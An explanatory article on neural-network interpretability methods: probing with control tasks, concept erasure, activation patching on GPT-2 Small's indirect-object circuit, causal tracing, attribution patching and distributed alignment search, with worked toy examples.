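# Finding Representations in Neural Networks by Their Causal Effect: Activation Patching and Distributed Alignment Search

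## Why readable information need not be used

Activation patching and distributed alignment search (DAS) are methods for locating information inside a neural network. Both change part of the network's internal activity, usually by copying in a value from a run on a different input, and record the effect on the output. They belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they test whether a network uses the information it contains, which an older technique, probing, leaves open. A probe is a small model that predicts some fact about the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's internal activity. If it predicts well, the activity contains the fact in readable form, but the network may not use it.

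### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network works in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that the network computes at one place for one input. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation for every token position, so "one place" in a language model means one component of one layer at one token position.

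Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If h is the stream before a layer, attention changes it to h′ = h + Attention(h), and the MLP then changes it to h′ + MLP(h′). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives these equations, leaving out a rescaling step. Following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), it treats the stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the components have written so far. Information that an early layer wrote can therefore stay in the stream after the last component that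 uses it has run.

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A single number seldom matches a single concept, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. If u is a direction of length 1, the dot product h·u measures how far the activation h extends along u, and the vector (h·u)u is the projection of h onto u. Subtracting the projection from h gives h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. For example, the projection of (3, 4) onto the first axis is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin. The projection onto a subspace is the sum of the projections onto perpendicular directions that span it.

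Subspaces are a natural place to look if layers use them to communicate. *Talking Heads* traced a case of this in two language models, where early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. The more general linear representation hypothesis, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) state it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, is that networks encode information in linear subspaces. They also cite strong evidence that some concepts do not fit this hypothesis.

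### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer and a position, runs the network on labelled inputs, and stores each activation h. A linear probe predicts the label from Wh + b. Training adjusts the weights W and the offset b to minimize errors on the stored examples, while the network stays frozen. The probe's score is its accuracy on inputs not used to fit the probe. If the score is good, a probe of that kind can decode the property.

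A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports a probe for named entities (people, places, organisations) that reached 93.5 per cent, but always guessing the most common label reaches 86.1 per cent on the same data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists stricter baselines, including a probe on a randomised copy of the network, because a classifier can extract a good deal of information even from random features.

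The probe may also have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using the language model ELMo. The real task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

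A linear probe scored 97.2 on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its score on the real tags largely by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

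*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this check to states along a chain of reasoning, where a probe might score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes outperform this control.

### A network with two coordinates

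Control tasks test whether the probe's success reflects the activation, but not what the rest of the network does with that activation. We can see this in a network small enough to check by hand.

Let z be the fact of interest, either 1 or −1. The hidden state is (3z, z + e), where e is noise drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, independently of z. The output is the sign of the second coordinate. The noise is too small to change that sign, so the output always equals z.

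A linear probe fitted by least squares uses the weights that minimise the average squared error in predicting z. Here, a weight of 1/3 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second gives zero error. Any weight on the second coordinate would add noise, so no other weights achieve this. With only two weights, the probe has almost no capacity to memorise data.

One input has z = 1, e = 0.2 and hidden state (3, 1.2), and another has z = −1, e = 0.3 and hidden state (−3, −0.7). If we copy the second input's first coordinate into the first input's state, we get (−3, 1.2). The probe's prediction flips to −1, but the network's output stays at 1. If we copy the second coordinate instead, we get (3, −0.7), and the output flips to −1 while the probe still predicts 1. The probe therefore relies on the first coordinate, a perfect copy of z that doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the second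 coordinate, which is a slightly noisy copy of z.

There are four possibilities for any piece of information at a given place. The last column gives the effect of deleting the direction the probe relies on.

| The information is | Example | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| readable and used | z in the second coordinate, for a probe that receives only that coordinate | output breaks |
| readable and unused | z in the first coordinate | no change |
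| used but missed by this probe | z in the second coordinate, for the probe that receives both | no change |
| neither | an extra coordinate of unrelated noise | no change |

Whether a probe misses a variable depends on the probe. A linear probe could have read the second coordinate, but using it would not have reduced the least-squares error. In other cases, no linear probe can recover the variable. Let a and b be independent and each 1 or −1, let the hidden state be (a, ab), and let the output be the product of the two coordinates, which is always b. No linear probe can sort the four possible states correctly by b, and least squares assigns both coordinates a weight of zero, even though the network uses b on every input.

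Information that can be read from a network but isn't used by it is easy to find in real networks. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the network's activations. More recently, *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) reported a near-perfect probe for calendar dates, but deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

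### Deleting the information to see what breaks

The obvious way to test for use is to remove the information and see whether the network's performance suffers. Elazar and colleagues named this amnesic probing and tried it on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their removal tool was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method of concept erasure, the general name for removing a property from activations. It runs as a loop:

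1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's null space, the directions its weights ignore.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does appreciably better than guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the rest of the network and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing anything at all may do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

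The model appeared to use part of speech, in a coarse version with 12 classes, to predict words. A probe identified it with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and removing the 264 directions that encoded it lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. A probe also identified the beginnings of phrases with 85.1 per cent accuracy, against 59.3 for guessing, but the model did not appear to use them, since removing them left word prediction accuracy at 94.2 per cent, slightly higher than before. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the drop in word prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

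The result about phrases applies only to BERT's last layer, when the word to be predicted is visible in the input. When BERT had to fill in a blank, removing information about where phrases begin lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removal had the largest effect in the middle layers. Information can be unused at one layer because the network already used it at an earlier one.

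Findings that a property is used can also be unreliable. To erase syntactic relations, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random is nearly as destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more harm than INLP. The paper also tested two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, running from the average activation of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Mean projection removed 41 directions to erase syntactic relations and left word prediction accuracy at 79.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 for random removal. LEACE left it at 86.8. BERT does seem to use syntax to predict words, but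 the drop to 7 per cent in the original experiment came mostly from the loss of other information.

Many studies delete only the single direction that the probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after such a deletion, in small sequence models that track a running state. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case (1.000 before and after in one model, 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another). Because the information was still present, neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needed it. Jiang also ran the full INLP loop on two tasks where deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Nine of ten model and task combinations then lost between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 4 per cent.

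In the two-coordinate network, the effect of erasure depends on the method. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, z + e), and the output is as accurate as before. A second round of probing and deletion removes the other coordinate and destroys the output. Mean projection destroys it in one step. The class averages are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and deleting the direction between them leaves (−0.3e, 0.9e), which doesn't contain z, so the output is no better than chance. This correctly shows that z matters, but the deleted direction points mostly along the coordinate that the network ignores. Thorough erasure can therefore show that a network relies on a property without identifying where the network reads it.

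Erasure also misses whatever the probes that guide it miss. With the hidden state (a, ab), the average activation is the same for both values of b, so LEACE and mean projection find nothing to remove. Elazar and colleagues cautioned that they had removed only linear information. Their results support this, since probes on later layers recovered part of speech to within 6 to 13 points of the usual accuracy after they erased it from any of BERT's first seven layers. In one trained model that Jiang reports, erasure succeeded completely by the linear standard, with a fresh probe at 51.4 per cent where chance is 50. The model still solved its task as well as before, presumably using information that no linear probe detected. Erasers for nonlinear information now exist, and the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) brings nonlinear probes down to near-random accuracy in some settings. However,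 Jiang points to earlier work in which protection against one kind of nonlinear probe failed against another. The network may also hold a spare copy of the information elsewhere, so Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from unchanged performance that information is unused.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the reliability of these tests in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* Their task was verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", for example, the verb must match "boy" and not "keys". Separately trained probes measured how fully an intervention changed the representation of the subject's grammatical number (completeness) and how well it preserved that of the other noun (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method has to do well on both. At the last layer, INLP scored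 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the activation across to the opposite value instead of deleting the property, scored 1.00 and 0.72, a reliability of 0.83.

Part of that gap may come from the measurement, since the checking probes had never been trained on activations with the grammatical number deleted and could behave erratically on them. Canby and colleagues think the problem is the idea of deletion itself, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. But replacing "boy" with "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, and running the network on it produces an activation to copy from.

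## Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose we want to know where a language model holds the identity of a landmark. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". We take the Eiffel Tower prompt as the source input and the Colosseum prompt as the base input, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda do in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), and proceed as follows:

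1. Run the model on the source input and store the activation of one component, such as an MLP's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the base input and record the output.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one. Later layers compute from the new value.
4. Compare the outputs of the two base runs.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation carries information that distinguishes the landmarks, and later layers use it. A probe could have shown only that the activation carries this information. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that each swap tests one component, so researchers repeat the swap across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

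A swap reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a location, so the experiment can't identify the components that handle those shared features. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest prompt pairs that isolate other differences. Asking for the Colosseum's city in one prompt and its country in the other changes which fact the model has to recall, and translating one prompt into Italian changes only the language. Zeroing a component removes everything it carries, so it doesn't let the experimenter choose which difference to test.

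*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early use of the method on language models, studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between input and output. Other papers call the method interchange intervention or resample ablation.

### The Mary and John circuit

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one task in one small model, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object. In a test on 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the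 time.

An attention head working at one position computes a query from the residual stream there and compares it with a key from each position up to that point. It then copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match best. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task, made up of 26 heads. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero. The main path has three steps:

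- At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) and Induction Heads (5.5 and 6.9) detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
- At the last token, four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) fetch this record and write it into the residual stream. The S stands for the subject, John.
- Three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) read it there through their queries. It steers their attention away from John and towards Mary, and they copy Mary to the output.

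The S-Inhibition Heads write a name signal (avoid "John") and a position signal (avoid whichever name came second in the first clause). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still John but now comes first, so only the position signal reverses. They measured the model's score for Mary minus its score for John, which averages about 3.55 without patching. Reversing the position signal lowered the difference to −0.99, so the model preferred John. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. The position signal therefore matters more, and it is close to a yes-or-no variable for whether the repeated name came first.

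In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda tracked the same flow by swapping the whole residual stream, one layer and position at a time, between two sentences that differ only in the giver's name. In early layers, the swap changed the answer only at the position of that name. Starting at layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-Inhibition Heads, it changed the answer at the last token instead.

The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it, and Makelov and colleagues found that swapping its entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the original answer.

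### Scoring a swap

A language model gives every token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference for the Mary and John sentence is

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

It equals the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so a difference of 3.5 means that the model considers Mary about 33 times as likely as John. If a swap changes LD to LD′, the fractional logit difference decrease used by Makelov and colleagues is

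1 − LD′/LD.

A swap with no effect scores 0 per cent, one that leaves the names tied scores 100 per cent, and one that changes LD from 3.5 to −3.5 scores 200 per cent. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead divides the change in LD by the full gap between the source run and the base run. A complete reversal scores 1 on that scale, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

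The simplest alternative is to count how often the answer flips, but this misses partial effects. A swap that lowers LD from 3.5 to 1.75 cuts the odds from 33 to about 6 without flipping the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a component with this effect matters, since three of them together would change the answer. When they swapped the whole residual stream at the last token after layer 8, LD fell by an average of 123.6 per cent, but only 54.8 per cent of answers flipped. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a network and consider flip counts better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis.

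Probability is continuous too, but it can hide components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the score of the name they attend to. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the probability of the right name in the base run was already only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly reduce it further. Their test found head 11.10 with logit difference but missed it with probability.

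Logit difference can also be misleading. If the base run strongly favours John, a swap that merely damages the model will bring the two names' scores closer together, which looks like partial success in changing the answer to Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each name's score separately.

### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers often call the input that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the answers can differ, using a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B:

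| How C depends on A and B | Restoring A alone | Corrupting A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | no effect | behaviour breaks |
| C needs either one | behaviour returns | no effect |

They also give an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted input consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head doesn't, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either one stops the circuit from completing the phrase. Restoring the neuron is enough because its stored activation already includes the head's effect from the clean run, so the result doesn't show that the circuit can work without the head.

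Either landmark prompt can count as the clean one. If copying an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run produces "Paris", that activation was sufficient for "Paris", and the Colosseum activation it replaced was necessary for "Rome". If the model outputs neither city, we can conclude only that the replaced activation was necessary for "Rome".

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a version of restoring they called causal tracing, which needs no second prompt. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's tokens, and restored clean activations one place at a time.

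In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs near that location recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

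The evidence for such a precise location is weaker than it first appeared. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it hardly stood out. Part of the peak also came from restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once, since it was lower when Zhang and Nanda restored each one separately and added up the effects.

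They suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation, and results from the IOI circuit offer some support. On clean sentences, the Name Movers give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise on the second "John", these heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to Mary and 0.21 to John. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 when the corruption changed a name instead. The noise had apparently damaged both the signal and the mechanism that reads it. Replacing tokens avoids unnatural inputs, although swapping activations can still create a combination that no input would produce.

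### Estimating many swaps from one gradient

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component and prompt pair, and *AtP* (2024) puts the number of components in the largest models at potentially billions. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let M be the score, a the activation in the base run and a′ the activation in the source run. The estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

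where the gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes as each number in a changes. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Nanda calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for every head and position in GPT-2 XL on a prompt of 100 tokens.

The estimate assumes that M changes linearly with a. Suppose instead that M is 0 when a is below 1 and a − 1 otherwise. Moving a from 0 to 3 raises M by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Nanda found the estimates decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream.

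Later comparisons have been mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates for connections between components explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089).

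*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the swap, which corrections based on the patched component alone cannot capture. It adds a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes along the direction of the swap. Because this term takes more computation, the method first estimates every effect without it, then corrects only the components where the term is large relative to the estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead makes a few exact swaps and uses the errors they reveal to adjust the other estimates. This cut the error in average effects on a factual recall task by 75 to 79 per cent.

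### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues found that removing all three Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They called eight of these other heads Backup Name Mover Heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a minimal model of such self-repair. A component x equals the input u, and the output is x + f, where f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise. Setting x to zero leaves the output at u, so x would appear irrelevant in a removal test, even though it alone produced the output before.

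Backups are hard to find in the intact network because they may do very little there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) remove each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the Name Movers, and look for heads whose removal has a larger effect the second time. This method scored 0.941 at separating the eight known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

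These heads may not be dormant. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that they oppose the main components all along, and that removing a main component only releases this opposition. To test this, they gradually changed the signal in a main component from its normal value to its opposite. A backup that switches on would show a jump, but most of the components they measured responded roughly linearly. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test did so, and all seven opposed the main signal. On either account, removing a component understates its contribution, but restoring it can still detect that contribution, as in the case where C needs only one of A and B.

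### Recommended practice in 2025 and 2026

The guides of 2023 and 2024 recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, and using logit difference as the main measure while checking others. They also recommend trying several input pairs, because the choice of pair affects which components appear. Zhang and Nanda's tests found at most one of the three Name Movers when they changed the second "John", but almost all of the tests found all three when they changed the two names in the first clause.

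Recent work largely follows this advice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes normalised logit difference as standard. Researchers still commonly use attribution patching to search large models, often in more accurate forms. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), for example, uses integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points between the two activations. Exact swaps are still the reference method for conclusions about individual components.

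Controls have also become stricter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a swap to outperform two control swaps, one from a source prompt with the same rule but different tokens and one that patches random heads outside the circuit. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) fixed its threshold in advance. A swap had to change the log-probability gap between two answers by more than 1 when a constraint applied, and by no more than 1 in either direction when the prompt no longer contained it.

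### What a whole activation carries

Swapping a whole activation transfers everything in it that differs between the two inputs, even when the swap is well controlled. The S-Inhibition Heads write information about both the repeated name and its position, and Wang and colleagues could separate these only by constructing sentences that changed one without the other. This method shows that the heads' output contains a position signal, but it doesn't identify which directions carry that signal.

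Swapping the whole state of the two-coordinate network from the previous section likewise flips the output without showing which coordinate matters. Swapping one coordinate at a time is enough to find out. But GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 coordinates, and the position signal may not line up with any one of them, so researchers have to search for the subspace to swap.

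## Learning which subspace to swap

There are too many candidate subspaces to test one by one. Even among whole neurons, there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, and a subspace can also lie at any angle to the neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed learning the subspace by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks. They called this distributed alignment search (DAS), where "distributed" means that one variable may be spread over many neurons. Their search took 502 seconds for a single layer of a small network.

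Gradient descent needs a target. DAS gets one from a hypothesis about how the network solves its task.

### From an algorithm to a training signal

The hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables and a rule for computing each one. In an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, one variable might be the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives an example with 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the source input. In the base, 7 + 5 produces a carry of 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77. If we copy the source's carry into the base computation, the algorithm outputs 32.

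We can work this out without running the network. If some subspace of the network's activation holds the carry, swapping that subspace should make the network output 32 as well. Neither the base nor the source input normally produces 32, so the network can't get it right by repeating its answer to either one.

DAS turns such predictions into training data:

1. Write the algorithm and pick a variable in it.
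2. Sample a base and a source input. Run the algorithm on both, copy the variable's value from source to base, and record the output y.
3. Freeze the network's weights. Pick a place in the network, and store its activation b for the base input and s for the source input.
4. Multiply both activations by a matrix R, which starts out random.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
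6. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the later layers compute an output.
7. Adjust R so that y becomes more probable, and repeat with new pairs.

R is orthogonal, which means that its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying by it turns the space (and may mirror it) without stretching it, and multiplying by its transpose Rᵀ undoes this. If D is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the patched activation is

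b* = Rᵀ[(I − D)Rb + DRs].

Geiger and colleagues call this swap a distributed interchange intervention. If R is the identity matrix, the swap reduces to patching k neurons. If k equals the full width of the activation, the swap reduces to patching the whole activation, whatever R is.

A shorter form of the equation shows what the swap does. Let A consist of the first k rows of R. Then

b* = b + AᵀA(s − b),

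where AᵀA projects onto the subspace that those rows span. We take the difference between the two activations, keep the part that lies in the subspace, and add it to the base. For a single direction u, this is b + ((s − b)·u)u. Recent studies such as *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) use this form, which requires learning only k rows. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional activation, that means 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

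The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the algorithm's prediction:

L(R) = −Σ log p(y | base input, with b replaced by b*).

The sum is over all training pairs. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and the values in each block can come from a different source input.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so an algorithm that merely matches the network's outputs doesn't explain how the network gets them. Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm and the network to respond the same way to interventions.

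To compare the algorithm with the network, we need an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network (a set of neurons or a subspace) and translates the states of that part into values of the variable. It may leave some of the network unassigned. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the input and the intervention first and then carrying them out in the algorithm. In the addition example, whenever we put the carry subspace into a state that means "no carry", the network must give the answer that the algorithm gives with a carry of 0.

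When a network has few enough possible inputs, we can check every swap. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a small network by hand so that it compares pairs of shapes. Each of the four input places holds one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of a base and a source. Their code confirms that the intended algorithm is an abstraction of this network.

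Trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly, and usually have far too many inputs to check them all. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps tested).

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is ordinary accuracy on the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an IIA of 100 per cent means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. When researchers test only a sample of swaps, a perfect score establishes exact abstraction only for that sample. Geiger and colleagues suggest using imperfect scores mainly to rank rival algorithms by how well they approximate the network.

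### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units rotate the input by 20 degrees:

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, so the output weights are 1 and 1 and the bias is −1.8. The answer is "true" if O is above zero. The network gets all four inputs right:

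| Input | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The obvious algorithm stores the first input as V₁ and the second as V₂, then checks whether both are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), copying V₁ from the source changes it from 0 to 1. Both variables are then 1, so the algorithm predicts "true".

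Suppose we align V₁ with the first hidden unit. Swapping H₁ changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves H₂ at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false", the wrong answer. Each hidden unit mixes both inputs, so swapping H₁ alone doesn't change the part of x₁ that H₂ carries.

Now rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before swapping. The new coordinates are

Y₁ = H₁ cos 20° + H₂ sin 20° = x₁

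Y₂ = −H₁ sin 20° + H₂ cos 20° = x₂

In these coordinates, the base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1). Swapping Y₁ gives (1, 1), which rotates back to the hidden state (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, which counts as "true", as predicted. The algorithm fits the network perfectly, but we can see this only in the rotated coordinates.

The example also shows that IIA can be high even for the wrong unit of analysis. Four inputs make 16 combinations of a base and a source, and swapping H₁, the wrong unit, gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, an IIA of 94 per cent. A swap that did nothing would match the prediction in 12, because copying V₁ changes the algorithm's answer in only four. In those four, swapping H₁ gives the predicted answer three times, and doing nothing never does. Swapping Y₁ gives the predicted answer in all 16.

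### How the training signal differs from a probe's

A probe and DAS both learn from labelled examples. A probe's label is a fact about one input, such as "the carry is 1", and its training does not involve the rest of the network. DAS uses pairs of inputs, and its label is the output that should follow a swap, such as "32". *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the high-level causal model as the source of supervision. The training signal passes through all the later layers, so swapping a direction that those layers ignore does not by itself reduce the loss, however clearly that direction encodes the carry.

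In the two-coordinate network from the first section, the hidden state is (3z, z + e) and the output is the sign of the second coordinate, but the best linear probe uses only the first. DAS would reject the first coordinate because swapping it gives an IIA of 50 per cent if the two values of z are equally common, while swapping the second gives 100 per cent.

But the direction halfway between the two axes gets a perfect score too, just as the second coordinate does, even though half of it lies along the first coordinate, which the network ignores. With the base state (3, 1.2) and the source state (−3, −0.7), swapping along this direction produces (−0.95, −2.75), and the output flips to −1, as it should. The large difference between the two states in the first coordinate helps push the second coordinate across zero. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the network reads the variable along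 the direction that DAS learned.

### Equality of equalities

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two tasks. In the first, hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm checks whether the left two objects match and whether the right two match, then compares the results. The network could also keep all four objects and make every comparison at the end.

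They trained small three-layer networks in which random vectors stood for the objects. The networks solved the task perfectly, including for vectors they had never seen. DAS then tested three high-level causal models, one with both equality relations as variables, one with only the left relation, and one with the identity of the first object. For a network with 16 units per layer and subspaces of eight dimensions, the scores were:

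| Variables in the algorithm | IIA in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both equality relations | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| left relation only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

True and false answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In layer 1, the algorithm with both relations fits the network perfectly. The scores drop sharply in layer 2, presumably because the network has begun to combine the relations.

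Rotation was essential to this result. Searching groups of neighbouring neurons without rotation gave a best IIA of 60 per cent for the two relations. Replacing the best learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73 per cent.

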